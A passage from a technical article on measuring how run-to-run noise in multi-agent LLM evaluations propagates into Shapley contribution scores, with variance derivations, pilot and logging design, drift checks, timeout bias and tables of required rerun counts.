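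That is twice the *AgentLens* figure, but it doesn't mean Sonnet was twice as consistent. Sonnet failed many of the tasks every time, and consistent failures raise the intraclass correlation as much as consistent passes do. The noise also varied between tasks. Half the tasks had a standard deviation of 0.007 or less across their runs, while tasks with mixed grades averaged 0.350. An overall noise figure can therefore be badly wrong for the one failed task the developers care about.

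*Business Arena* groups runs by model instead of by task. Its intraclass correlation for a single run, the share of the variance in final worth that lies between models, was 0.626. Averaging k runs divides the run-to-run variance σ²_W by k, so the reliability of the average is σ²_B/(σ²_B + σ²_W/k), where σ²_B is the variance between groups. The table applies this formula to all three studies.

| Study | Groups | One run | Five runs | Ten runs |
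|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podivilov and colleagues | Test points | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Sediqin and colleagues | Tasks | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Pan and colleagues | Models | 0.626 | 0.893 | 0.944 |

Pan and colleagues checked their result by repeatedly splitting each model's ten runs into two sets of five and ranking the models separately on each set. The average rank correlation between the two sets was 0.898. All the runs took place in one simulated market, so the correlation doesn't show whether the ranking would hold in another.

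*ReasonBENCH* also measured how often noise reverses a comparison. On HotpotQA, the best strategy beat its nearest competitor in only 77 per cent of comparisons between single runs, even though each run's score was an average over many questions. Potmatitis and colleagues then split the variance of the results on individual questions. Repeat effects, in which a run does better or worse on all its questions at once, accounted for 1.2 per cent when the strategies varied and 0.6 per cent when the models did. The unexplained remainder was 24.8 per cent for strategies and 26.7 per cent for models. This remainder is a better guide than the repeat effects to run-to-run noise on a single question, because it includes cases where one question passes on one run and fails on the next while another does the reverse.

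Many benchmark results come from a single run. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 combinations of model and agent software on 107 planning and scheduling problems, but ran only one of them, which used DeepSeek V4 Pro, three times. That combination's average pass rate was 27.10 per cent, or 87 passes in 321 attempts. It could have passed the same 29 problems every time or a different 29 each time, so the average alone cannot separate variance between tasks from variance within them. The top two combinations passed 35.51 and 34.58 per cent of the problems, a difference of one problem.

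Li and colleagues also compared an agent with and without a set of written instructions for such problems, using one complete run for each condition. This resembles comparing two coalitions. On the 32 easy problems, the pass rate was 62.50 per cent without the instructions and 46.88 per cent with them. If those problems were as noisy as the 32 test points in *AgentLens*, the standard error of the difference would be about 9 percentage points, and a fall of 15.6 points would be suggestive but not conclusive. Li and colleagues call the comparison descriptive.

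### Why the figures may not apply to reduced teams

All five studies tested single agents or single models with a reasoning strategy, even where the agent dealt with simulated users or competitors, so none of the measurements above comes from removing members of a team. Lu and colleagues repeated real removals on PlanCraft, but the rank correlations they report do not give the variance of any particular coalition.

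The noise depends on the success rate, so developers who measured only a very reliable full team would greatly underestimate the noise in a reduced one. If success falls from 95 to 60 per cent without the tester, the single-run variance rises from 0.0475 to 0.24. A reduced team may also fail in new ways, such as waiting for a message from the absent agent until time runs out.

Reliability also depends on how much the things being compared differ. The 15 models in *Business Arena* were easy to tell apart because their average final worth had a ninefold range. Coalitions of one team may differ much less. In the three-agent example, treating the eight coalitions as the groups gives an intraclass correlation of 0.32 when absent agents are removed. When a weaker model replaces them, the correlation is only 0.07, using the success rates from the earlier example. With ten runs of every coalition,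 the reliability is 0.83 under removal and 0.42 under replacement.

### Designing the pilot

For a failed task, the pilot should begin with fresh runs of the full team. In the study by Sediqin and colleagues, between 17 and 56 per cent of the tasks that an agent had originally failed received mixed grades over five repeats, with at least one pass or partial pass. If the full team now succeeds nine times out of ten, the original failure was mostly bad luck, and the developers may decide the task needs no further analysis.

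Otherwise, the next coalitions to run are the empty one, unless a rule fixes its value, and every team that lacks one agent. The full and empty coalitions determine the total that the scores divide. Running the team without an agent shows whether the others can work without it. Including the full coalition, that makes five coalitions for three agents and ten for eight. But with eight agents, 182 of the 256 coalitions have three to five members, so the pilot should also include a few of these, chosen at random.

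Ten runs of each coalition are a reasonable start on a single task, but they give only a rough success rate. The planner alone, with a true success rate of 0.10, fails all ten runs 35 per cent of the time. Putting the observed rate of 0 into p(1 − p)/r then wrongly gives a variance of 0. For planning, the developers can instead use the maximum single-run variance of 0.25, or an interval designed for small samples.

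If the target is an average over tasks, it is better to spread the same number of runs over more tasks. Thirty tasks with three runs each, or 90 runs per coalition, would give a usable estimate of both the variance between tasks and the variance between runs of the same task. The tasks should be a random sample of the team's real work, because selecting borderline tasks, which the team sometimes passes and sometimes fails, would exaggerate the variance between runs.

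#### What to hold fixed and what to log

Every run should use the same model version, provider, prompts, tools, time limits and grader, and start from the same environment state. Developers should keep any variation that the team will meet in real use. If agents normally work in parallel, making them take turns would remove the timing noise, but the results would describe a different team. Saved search results are more useful for questions about one past task than for questions about future work on the live web.

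For each run, the log should contain:

- the coalition, task, batch and start time
- the model version and provider that the service reports, and all settings
- every message and tool response, in order and with its time
- the number of tokens and the reason the run ended
- the final output, the grade and the version of the grader

Knowing why a run ended helps separate agent failures from infrastructure failures. In *AgentLens*, Kimi K2.6 came last with a quality index of 28.1, which alone would have made the model look incompetent, but reviews of its tool use traced most of the trouble to OpenRouter's handling of tool calls.

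Sediqin and colleagues exclude runs that fail because of infrastructure, which they identify by signs such as exhausted credit, a crashed environment or a run with no tool calls. The last sign is risky for reduced teams. A planner working alone may have no tools, so a run without tool calls can be a genuine failure. If the planner fails nine runs out of ten and the rule discards five of those failures, its observed success rate doubles from 0.10 to 0.20. The developers should write the exclusion rule before they see any grades, check that it suits every coalition, and report how many runs it removes from each.

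#### Separating the grader from the agents

To measure the grader's noise separately, developers can save the final outputs and grade each one several times. Any differences between an output's grades must come from the grader. When Sediqin and colleagues ran the grading scripts for their 108 tasks five times on the same outputs, each output got the same verdict every time. When a grader is this consistent, all the variation comes from the agents and their environment.

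With a random grader, the two sources add up. Suppose the grader makes the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time, whether the run succeeded or failed, and makes a fresh decision each time it sees the output. For the planner and coder, with a true success rate of 0.60, the expected grade is 0.58 and its single-run variance is 0.2436. Of this, 0.1536 comes from the agents and 0.09 from the grader. With r runs and g gradings of each, the variance of the average grade is

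$$\frac{0.1536}{r}+\frac{0.09}{rg}$$

For ten runs, grading each output three times instead of once lowers the variance from 0.024 to 0.018. This is worthwhile if grading costs much less than running the team. Repeated grading does not correct errors that the grader makes every time it reads the same output. Finding those errors requires checking a sample of the grades by hand or with an independent test.

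#### Detecting drift between batches

Drift distorts the estimates most when developers finish all of one coalition's runs before starting the next. Suppose they finish the runs for the planner and coder on Monday, and an overnight update then lowers the success rate of the coder and tester from 0.55 to 0.45. The planner's measured lead over the tester would rise from 0.05 to 0.10, although neither agent's role had changed. Running every coalition in each batch, in random order, spreads the effect of an update over all of them.

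Each batch should also include an *anchor*, a configuration that developers run unchanged every time. The full team is a natural choice. Podivilov and colleagues use a stored anchor run to find faults in new versions of their coding assistant. Here the team stays the same, so a change in the anchor's results points to the model, the provider or the environment.

The success-rate formula can be used to test for drift between batches of runs. Suppose the full team succeeds 9, 8, 4 and 3 times in four batches of ten runs. The overall success rate is 0.60, so without drift the batch rates should have a variance of about 0.024. Their actual variance is 0.087. By a chi-squared test, differences at least this large would occur about 1.3 per cent of the time without drift. The developers should look for a cause before pooling the batches.

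Anchors with few runs detect only large changes. With 20 runs in each of two batches and a success rate of 0.70, the standard error of the difference is 0.145, so even a fall of 0.20 could easily be due to chance. Combining the results of several coalitions makes the test more sensitive.

Sediqin and colleagues found a discrepancy of this kind in their data. With the same configuration, Sonnet had mixed grades on 25.3 per cent of 87 tasks in one campaign and on 46.0 per cent of a 50-task subset in another. They take this as evidence that five runs give only a sample of an agent's behaviour. But drift is also a plausible explanation. If nothing had changed, the probability of a difference this large would be between 1 and 2 per cent, by a rough calculation that treats the two sets of results as independent. An anchor in both campaigns would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

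## How noise in success rates passes into Shapley scores

Suppose the developers in the three-agent example have completed the pilot, found no drift, and run every coalition five times. They have eight observed success rates, each with a standard error. Because the Shapley formula is linear, they can calculate the standard error of each score from the standard errors of the rates.

### The variance of a score

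The usual formula is a sum of marginal contributions, each of which is the difference between two coalition values. Collecting the terms gives every coalition a single weight:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N}a_i(S)\,v(S),\qquad a_i(S)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!} & \text{if } i\in S\\[2ex] -\dfrac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} & \text{if } i\notin S\end{cases}$$

For the planner this gives

φ_P = ⅓ × [v(P) − v(∅) + v(PCT) − v(CT)] + ⅙ × [v(PC) − v(C) + v(PT) − v(T)].

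An error in a success rate changes a Shapley score by the error times that rate's weight in the score. If the planner and coder succeed together four times out of five instead of the expected three, their observed rate is 0.20 too high. This raises the planner's and the coder's scores by 0.033 each and lowers the tester's by 0.067.

When the runs are independent, the variance of a weighted sum is the sum of the variances, each multiplied by its squared weight. With p_S as the success rate of coalition S, the variance of a score is therefore

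$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_i)=\sum_{S\subseteq N}a_i(S)^2\,\frac{p_S(1-p_S)}{r}$$

The table works this out for the planner with one run per coalition.

| Coalition | Weight | Variance of one run | Squared weight × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| P | 1/3 | 0.0900 | 0.0100 |
| C | −1/6 | 0.2400 | 0.0067 |
| T | −1/6 | 0.0475 | 0.0013 |
| PC | 1/6 | 0.2400 | 0.0067 |
| PT | 1/6 | 0.0900 | 0.0025 |
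| CT | −1/3 | 0.2475 | 0.0275 |
| PCT | 1/3 | 0.2100 | 0.0233 |
| **Total** | | | **0.0780** |

The square root of the total is 0.279, so the planner's standard error is 0.279/√r. The same calculation for the other agents gives:

| Agent | True score | Standard error, one run | Standard error, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.125 | 0.279 | 0.125 |
| Coder | 0.500 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| Tester | 0.075 | 0.272 | 0.122 |

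With five runs, the planner's standard error is as large as its score, while the coder's is a quarter of its score. The three agents' standard errors are almost equal because each score is calculated from the success rates of all eight coalitions, so agents with smaller scores have larger errors relative to their scores.

The score of an agent that contributes nothing is just as hard to measure. If adding the tester never changed any coalition's true success rate, its true score would be 0, but the standard error of its estimated score with five runs would still be 0.120. Under a normal approximation, the estimate would fall above 0.1 or below −0.1 in about 40 per cent of measurements.

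#### When errors are shared

The formula assumes that each coalition has its own independent runs. Jia and Pei (2026) derive a more general version in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*. Their players are data providers, such as hospitals, that each contribute a random sample of records to train a model. They write the variance of a score as the sum of the marginal contributions' variances, each multiplied by its squared weight, plus terms for their covariances. With independent runs the covariances are zero, because two marginal contributions of the same agent never share a coalition.

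The covariances matter when coalitions share a source of error. In one of Jia and Pei's examples, a player adds the same random amount to every coalition it joins. The player's score has the full variance of that amount because averaging over coalitions does not reduce it.

Developers might store one tester report and reuse it in all four coalitions that include the tester. If the report gives all four success rates the same error, with variance s², the tester's score also gets an error with variance s², because the weights of those coalitions add up to 1. Four independent errors, each with variance s², would add only 0.278s² to the score's variance.

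Jia and Pei also prove that the sample variance of the scores from independent realised games is an unbiased estimate of a score's variance. Developers can therefore check the formula by calculating a separate score from each of five batches, with one run of every coalition in each, and dividing the sample variance of the five scores by five. This estimate includes the effect of errors shared within a batch, provided that the batches are independent. The check is rough, however, because if the scores are roughly normal, the estimated variance has a standard deviation of about 70 per cent of the true variance.

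### The effect of team size

The formula becomes simpler if every coalition has the same single-run variance, σ². The marginal contribution to a coalition of k other agents has a weight of 1 divided by n × C(n−1, k), where C(n−1, k) is the number of such coalitions. Each marginal contribution involves two coalition values. Squaring the weights and adding them up gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_i)=\frac{\sigma^2}{r}\cdot\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{1}{\binom{n-1}{k}}$$

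In the next table, the factor is everything after σ²/r. The last column uses the largest possible variance for a pass-or-fail grade, 0.25.

| Agents | Coalitions | Factor | Largest standard error, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.556 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.333 | 0.129 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.213 | 0.103 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.144 | 0.085 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.103 | 0.072 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.076 | 0.062 |

In the three-agent example, the average single-run variance over the eight coalitions is 0.146. Using it as σ² gives a standard error of 0.284/√r, close to the exact results, so the simple formula is good enough for planning.

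The factor falls as the team grows because each score averages over more coalitions, but large teams are still hard to measure. Going from three agents to eight divides the variance by about 7 but multiplies the number of runs by 32, and scores tend to be smaller when more agents share the total.

The average also weights coalitions very unevenly. Four coalitions have a weight of 1/n or −1/n in an agent's score: the empty one, the agent alone, the full team, and the full team without the agent. These four account for between 75 and 82 per cent of the score's variance in teams of three to eight. With eight agents, the other 252 coalitions contribute less than a fifth of the variance.

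For an average over m fixed tasks, σ²/r becomes σ²_W/(mr), where σ²_W is the within-task variance from the pilot. This covers only run-to-run noise, and a different choice of tasks would add more. With three runs on each of 100 tasks, as in the study by Lu and colleagues, run-to-run noise could give each score in a team of five a standard error of up to 0.013. This standard error is slightly larger than the median absolute effect of replacing an agent's model, 0.012, so many individual replacement scores may be indistinguishable from zero.

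### The variance of a gap

Developers deciding which agent to work on need the order of the Shapley scores. That order depends on the differences between agents' scores, and the difference between two scores has a simpler formula than either score.

A coalition that contains both agents has the same weight in both scores, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A coalition that contains neither agent cancels for the same reason. This leaves the coalitions that contain exactly one of the two. Let R be a set of k other agents. In agent i's score, the coalition R ∪ {i} has the weight k!(n−k−1)!/n!, and in agent j's score it has the weight −(k+1)!(n−k−2)!/n!. The difference between these weights simplifies to k!(n−k−2)!/(n−1)!, which gives

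$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\sum_{R\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|R|!\,(n-|R|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[v(R\cup\{i\})-v(R\cup\{j\})\bigr]$$

A lucky or unlucky series of runs by the full team therefore changes every score by the same amount and cannot change the ranking. The variance again comes from squaring the weights. For the planner and tester, all the weights are ½ or −½, so the variance of the gap is

¼ × (0.0900 + 0.0475 + 0.2400 + 0.2475) / r = 0.156/r.

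With five runs, the standard error is 0.177, more than three times the true gap of 0.05. The table shows the probability that each pair is ranked in the wrong order, calculated with a normal approximation.

| Pair | True gap | Standard error, five runs | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner over tester | 0.050 | 0.177 | 39% |
| Coder over planner | 0.375 | 0.183 | 2% |
| Coder over tester | 0.425 | 0.176 | 0.8% |

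The normal approximation ignores ties, which are common with so few runs. An exact calculation over all possible results puts the planner ahead in 50.0 per cent of measurements, the tester ahead in 28.5 per cent, and the two level in 21.5 per cent. Splitting the ties evenly brings the error rate back to 39 per cent. With a single run per coalition, the tester led in only 22 per cent of batches, because nearly half ended in a tie. Outright reversals can therefore become more common at first as developers add runs.

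If every coalition has the same noise, the factor for the gap between two agents' scores in a team of n agents equals the factor for a single score in a team of n − 1. The factor for the gap is 1 for three agents, 0.556 for four and 0.333 for five.

This gives a rough check on *MACGen*, where the reviewer's Shapley score was 2.94 percentage points higher than the planner's. If each of the 119 tasks was attempted once and the within-task variance was 0.128, as in *AgentLens*, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.128/119), or 3.3 points, which is larger than the gap itself.

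### Fresh runs and stored results

These calculations use the same observed success rate for a coalition in every score. If the coalition were run again at each lookup instead, the scores need not add up to the full team's gain, as Naudot and colleagues proved in *llmSHAP*.

For example, the planner-and-coder coalition has a weight of 1/6 in the planner's score, 1/6 in the coder's and −1/3 in the tester's. These weights add to zero, so the coalition's result cancels out of the sum of the three scores if all three use the same result. But if the coalition succeeds in the runs used to score the planner and coder, and fails in the run used to score the tester, the sum includes an extra 1/3.

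Naudot and colleagues add that averaging several fresh runs at every lookup reduces the mismatch but does not eliminate it, because the averages still differ from one lookup to the next. Storing the average and using it in every score eliminates the mismatch.

Storing results does not make an agent's score more precise for a given r. Each coalition appears once in that agent's weighted sum, so the variance is the same whether the other agents' scores use the same runs or different ones. The planner's standard error is 0.279/√r in both cases.

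Storing each coalition's result reduces the number of runs from n × 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ, so a team of eight agents needs 256 runs instead of 2,048. With three agents and 24 runs, starting a fresh run at every lookup gives the planner's score a standard error of 0.279. Running each of the eight coalitions three times and storing the averages reduces the standard error to 0.161.

Storing results can also make the gap between two agents' scores more precise, because noise from coalitions that contain both agents or neither cancels only if both scores use the same results. This makes almost no difference in the three-agent example. With eight agents and equal noise, the variance of a gap is 0.103σ²/r with stored results and 0.152σ²/r with fresh ones.

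Naudot and colleagues tested their methods by asking GPT-4.1-mini to diagnose a disease from a list of symptoms and scoring each symptom's influence on the answer. They used the scores from fresh runs as the standard and measured how similar the other methods' scores were. The similarity was most stable for stored results as the number of symptoms changed. But the fresh-run scores are also noisy, so the comparison shows how well the two methods agree, not how close either is to the expected scores.

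#### Exact sums of noisy numbers

Scores that add up correctly can still be badly wrong. In both single-run batches described earlier, the three scores added up to exactly 1, yet the planner scored 0.167 in one and −0.167 in the other. Storing results also makes the total only slightly more precise. With one run per coalition, its standard error is 0.458 if the program stores results and 0.479 if it uses fresh runs.

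Researchers often call Shapley scores "exact" when they are computed from every coalition instead of a sample of joining orders. These scores can still contain errors from the coalition values. For example, the exact scores for HotpotQA in *More Is Not Always Better* come from 100 questions and one random seed. Answers are graded by F1, which measures how much their words overlap with those of the correct answer.

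The paper also gives average grades over ten seeds for 11 of the 32 subsets of components. Tool use alone had the highest grade with the original seed (0.284) but averaged 0.233 over ten seeds. The grades of the second and third best subsets also fell, as one would expect if luck had helped all three reach the top. Replacing the original values for these 11 subsets with their averages, and keeping the other 21 values, changes the Shapley scores as follows.

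| Component | Reported, one seed | With 11 ten-seed averages |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.177 | 0.156 |
| Structured reasoning | 0.028 | 0.016 |
| Reflection | 0.004 | −0.005 |
| Memory | −0.016 | −0.002 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.035 |

Tool use still ranks first by a wide margin and planning still ranks last, but reflection and memory swap places. The change in memory's score comes mostly from the coalition with everything except memory. That coalition's grade fell from 0.254 to 0.170, and its weight in memory's score is −1/5. The second column is not final either, since most of its inputs still come from one seed.

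Measures of interaction are much more sensitive to noise than Shapley scores. The paper reports an extra benefit of 0.175 when tool use, structured reasoning and reflection work together, beyond what the components achieve alone and in pairs. Calculating this benefit involves adding and subtracting eight coalition values at full weight, so with equal, independent noise its variance is 8σ²/r, compared with 0.213σ²/r for a Shapley score in a team of five. The paper calls the finding exploratory, and using the ten-seed averages where available reduces the estimated benefit to 0.093.

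### Noise and bias

So far the observed success rates have been right on average. Heese, Mücke and colleagues (2023), in *Shapley Values with Uncertain Value Functions*, also cover errors that do not average out. They write each measured value as v(S) + ν(S), where ν(S) is a random error whose distribution may depend on the coalition. The expected score is then φᵢ + Γᵢ, with

$$\Gamma_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nu(S\cup\{i\})-\nu(S)\bigr]$$

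Γᵢ is the average change in the mean error when agent i joins. If the mean error is the same in every coalition, including the empty one, it cancels in every marginal contribution and Γᵢ is zero. Ordinary run-to-run noise meets this condition because its mean is zero whatever the success rate. The variance of the error can differ between coalitions without shifting the scores.

If the mean error depends on the coalition, the scores shift. Heese and colleagues prove that the expected scores are then the Shapley scores of a different game, in which each coalition S has the value v(S) plus the sum of Γⱼ over its members j. The shifted scores therefore satisfy symmetry, efficiency and the other conditions for that game, so checking these conditions cannot reveal the bias.

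To show how errors with a constant mean behave, they generated 10,000 data points with twelve input features, fitted a linear regression, and scored each feature by how much it helped the model predict the target. The value of a coalition was the model's R² with every feature outside the coalition set to zero. They then added two kinds of noise to these values. One added 0.05 to a coalition's value with probability 0.33, and the other was normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The first kind raises every value by 0.0165 on average, but neither kind changes the expected scores.

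Heese and colleagues found that noise greatly increased the variance of a feature's marginal contributions across coalitions. Without noise, this variance was at most 0.00005. The first kind of noise added 0.0011, in some cases more than a million times the original variance, and the second added 0.0002. These figures describe a single marginal contribution to a randomly chosen coalition. A score computed from all 4,096 coalitions is much more precise. If each coalition is measured once, the first kind of noise gives a standard deviation of 0.033 for a single marginal contribution but a standard error of 0.004 for the full score. This error is small compared with the highest feature score, 0.235, but larger than the four lowest scores.

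The variation between an agent's marginal contributions is also distinct from measurement error. The planner's true contributions range from 0.05 to 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.048 under the Shapley weights. More reruns would not reduce this spread, because the planner helps some coalitions more than others.

#### Timeouts that hit larger teams

A time limit can cause the kind of error that shifts scores. Agents that exchange messages need more time as the team grows, so a limit that never stops one agent may often stop a team of three. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) studies teams in simulated environments where time spent planning, talking and waiting counts towards a fixed limit. The environment moves forward only when every agent has an active plan, so the whole team waits for the slowest one. If each agent were slow in 5 per cent of rounds, independently of the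 others, a team of three would wait in 14 per cent of rounds and a team of eight in 34 per cent.

Suppose that in the three-agent example, timeouts stop 5 per cent of the two-agent runs and 20 per cent of the full team's runs, whether or not those runs would have succeeded.

| | Without timeouts | With timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 0.600 | 0.570 |
| PT | 0.100 | 0.095 |
| CT | 0.550 | 0.523 |
| PCT | 0.700 | 0.560 |
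| **Score of P** | **0.125** | **0.082** |
| **Score of C** | **0.500** | **0.445** |
| **Score of T** | **0.075** | **0.033** |

The tester's score falls by more than half, although no agent has become worse at its job. The ranking stays the same because most of the drop comes from the full team's measured success rate, which affects every agent's score equally and so cancels out in the difference between any two scores.

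Timeouts that depend on a particular agent are more dangerous for the ranking. Suppose the planner writes long plans, and 20 per cent of the runs with the planner and coder reach the time limit, while the coder and tester always finish in time. The measured success rate of the planner and coder falls from 0.60 to 0.48. The expected gap between planner and tester changes from 0.05 to −0.01, which puts the tester ahead. Extra runs make this wrong order more likely and the developers more confident in it. The tester comes out ahead about 52 per cent of the time with five runs per coalition, and about 79 per cent with 1,000.

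Whether a timeout is a measurement error depends on the coalition value that the developers want to measure. If the team will work under the same time limit in real use, a timeout should count as a failure in v(S). If the limit exists only in the experiment, counting timeouts as failures biases the estimate.

#### How large such effects are

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured a similar effect for memory and processing power. Anthropic ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six levels of resource limits. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 per cent under the strictest limits to 0.5 per cent with no limits, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points. On SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, giving the agent five times the memory raised the success rate by only 1.54 percentage points.

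A crash changes a coalition value only if the run would otherwise have succeeded. When Anthropic raised the limits from the strictest level to three times that level, errors fell by 3.7 points but the success rate did not change significantly, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Above that level, success rose faster than errors fell, because the agent could use methods that needed more memory. These tests involved single agents, so they do not show how the effect varies between coalitions, but several agents sharing one machine would probably reach a memory limit sooner than one agent.

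Such bias does not affect every experiment. *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend* (2026) compares six arrangements of one or more model calls on programming tasks and records why each unsolved run failed. In 375 cases the program ran and failed a test, and in five it did not execute. No run timed out, although one arrangement took 2.6 times as long per task as another, and no model call reached its output limit. However, the 30-second time limit seems to have applied only to running the finished program, so it would not have stopped a slow conversation between agents.

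Developers can look for this bias by counting timeouts, crashes and cut-off outputs separately for each coalition. The order of two closely ranked agents depends more on the coalitions that contain only one of them than on the full team, even if the full team has the most timeouts.

The developers can also set better limits before the main measurement. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team first ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than they needed, then chose limits that did not affect the final results. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. For Shapley scores, the developers should test the limits on the slowest coalitions, which may include some where the agents keep waiting for one that is missing.

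## How many reruns are needed

Developers can use the variance formula to calculate how many runs they need per coalition. They first decide how much error they can accept in a score, or how small a gap between two agents they need to detect.

### Runs for a single score

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. This distance is the interval's *half-width*, h. If every coalition has the same single-run variance σ², the variance of a score in a team of n agents is Fₙσ²/r, where Fₙ is the factor calculated earlier for each team size (0.556 for three agents and 0.076 for eight). Setting 1.96 standard errors equal to h and solving for r gives

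$$r=\frac{1.96^2\,\sigma^2F_n}{h^2}$$

The table shows the worst case, in which every coalition succeeds half the time and σ² is 0.25, with r rounded up.

| Agents | Runs per coalition, h = 0.10 | Total runs | Runs per coalition, h = 0.05 | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54 | 432 | 214 | 1,712 |
| 4 | 33 | 528 | 129 | 2,064 |
| 5 | 21 | 672 | 82 | 2,624 |
| 6 | 14 | 896 | 56 | 3,584 |
| 7 | 10 | 1,280 | 40 | 5,120 |
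| 8 | 8 | 2,048 | 30 | 7,680 |

Halving the half-width takes about four times as many runs. Larger teams need fewer runs per coalition but more in total. They may also need a smaller half-width, because the team's value is divided among more agents. If a team of eight succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the empty coalition never does, the average score per agent is 0.10.

The three-agent example is less noisy than the worst case. With its true success rates, 30 runs per coalition give every agent's interval a half-width of 0.10 or less. The total is 210 runs, because the empty coalition always fails and needs no runs. An interval with a half-width of 0.10 would just exclude zero if centered on the planner's true score of 0.125, but not if centered on the tester's score of 0.075.

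If the target is the average over a fixed set of m tasks, runs on all the tasks count toward the total, so mr replaces r in the formula. With five agents, running each coalition once on each of 21 tasks could then give a half-width of 0.10.

### Runs to put two agents in order

Let Δ be the true gap between two agents' scores and V the variance of its estimate with one run per coalition. The gap equals 1.96 standard errors when

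$$r=\frac{1.96^2\,V}{\Delta^2}$$

With this many runs, the developers have only about a 50 per cent chance of a clear result, because the estimated gap is as likely to fall below the true gap as above it. The probability of detecting a real difference is called *power*. For 80 per cent power, the true gap must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, which takes about twice as many runs.

| Pair | True gap | V | Runs per coalition, 50% power | Runs per coalition, 80% power |
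|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder over tester | 0.425 | 0.154 | 4 | 7 |
| Coder over planner | 0.375 | 0.167 | 5 | 10 |
| Planner over tester | 0.050 | 0.156 | 241 | 491 |

It takes few runs to rank the coder first, but about fifty times as many to separate the planner from the tester. Only P, T, PC and CT affect the order of the planner and tester, so the developers can leave out the other coalitions, which cancel from the gap between the two. Running each of the four 241 times takes 964 runs, compared with 1,687 for all seven coalitions whose results vary. For 80 per cent power, the four coalitions need 1,964 runs in total.

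Detecting a gap of 0.05 may not be worth the extra runs. If the planner and tester are equally easy to improve, a gap that small hardly matters to the decision. Developers should therefore set Δ to the smallest gap that would change what they do, rather than to the gap in the pilot, which is mostly noise. If only a gap of at least 0.15 would matter, 55 runs of each of the four coalitions give 80 per cent power to detect it. A smaller gap would then probably go undetected, and the developers could treat the two agents as tied.

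Before a pilot, the worst-case table also works for gaps between two agents' scores, because the factor for a gap in a team of n is the same as the factor for a score in a team of n − 1. In a team of four, only 8 of the 16 coalitions affect the gap between any given pair. Detecting a gap of 0.10 with 50 per cent power takes 54 runs of each of these coalitions, the number in the table's row for three agents. With 80 per cent power, it takes 110 runs of each.

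#### Comparison with ordinary benchmark tests

With only two agents, the difference between their Shapley scores equals the difference between their success rates when each works alone, which is the usual way to compare two systems on a benchmark. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) calculated sample sizes for such comparisons from 60,000 agent runs in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three models with two sets of agent software at two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software repair problems.

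The success rate over a complete pass through the tasks had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5. At the median, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents with 80 per cent power takes nine passes per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the number of passes for a 2-point difference to 14. Developers who compare many pairs of agents need a stricter threshold because each extra comparison is another chance of a false positive.

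If every coalition were as noisy as the median system, a gap of 2 points would take five passes per coalition with three agents and three passes with four. The number per coalition falls because the gap averages over more coalitions. The total rises from 18 passes for the two systems to 20 for three agents and 24 for four.

In *ReasonBENCH*, Potamitis and colleagues calculated that the standard deviation between runs could be at most about 0.021 for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05 between two reasoning strategies or models. Nine runs would be enough to show that a configuration exceeded this limit, but they chose 30, partly because some of their other calculations needed more data. Developers can apply the same check after a pilot to see whether the planned number of runs could answer their question.

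#### The normal approximation with few runs

The sample sizes above assume that the errors follow a normal distribution and that the developers know the variances. The first assumption makes little difference when comparing the coder with the planner. With five runs per coalition, their estimated gap can only be a multiple of 0.1, so it must reach 0.4 to exceed 0.358, which is 1.96 true standard errors. The exact probability of this is 56 per cent, compared with 54 per cent under the normal approximation.

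Not knowing the variances is a more serious problem. The planner fails all five runs alone 59 per cent of the time. In 35 per cent of measurements it fails all five runs both alone and with the tester, and the formula p(1 − p) then gives both coalitions an estimated variance of zero. If the coder succeeds twice alone and three times with the tester in such a measurement, the estimated standard error of the gap is 0.155 instead of 0.183, so the interval is 15 per cent too narrow.

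One remedy is to treat each round, meaning one run of every relevant coalition, as a separate estimate of the gap. The developers then measure the spread between rounds and use the *t*-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in that spread. This adds about two rounds, so comparing the coder and planner with 80 per cent power takes about 12 rounds instead of 10.

The same correction is negligible in large samples. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) examines changes to a harness, the software that connects a model to its task. To detect an average gain of 3 points with 80 per cent power, the study would need 124 independent harness lineages under the normal approximation and 126 under the *t*-distribution.

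Bjarnason and colleagues tested whether their scores were normally distributed, and 11 of the 12 combinations passed. But each score was an average over 500 tasks, and such averages tend towards a normal distribution. The result therefore doesn't justify assuming normality for five pass-or-fail runs on one failed task.

### Giving some coalitions more runs

So far every coalition has had the same number of runs. Since some coalitions are noisier than others, and some have larger weights in the scores, an unequal division can be more efficient. Suppose the developers want to minimise the sum of the variances of all the scores. With r_S runs of coalition S, this sum is

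$$\sum_S\frac{A_S\,\sigma_S^2}{r_S},\qquad A_S=\sum_{i\in N}a_i(S)^2$$

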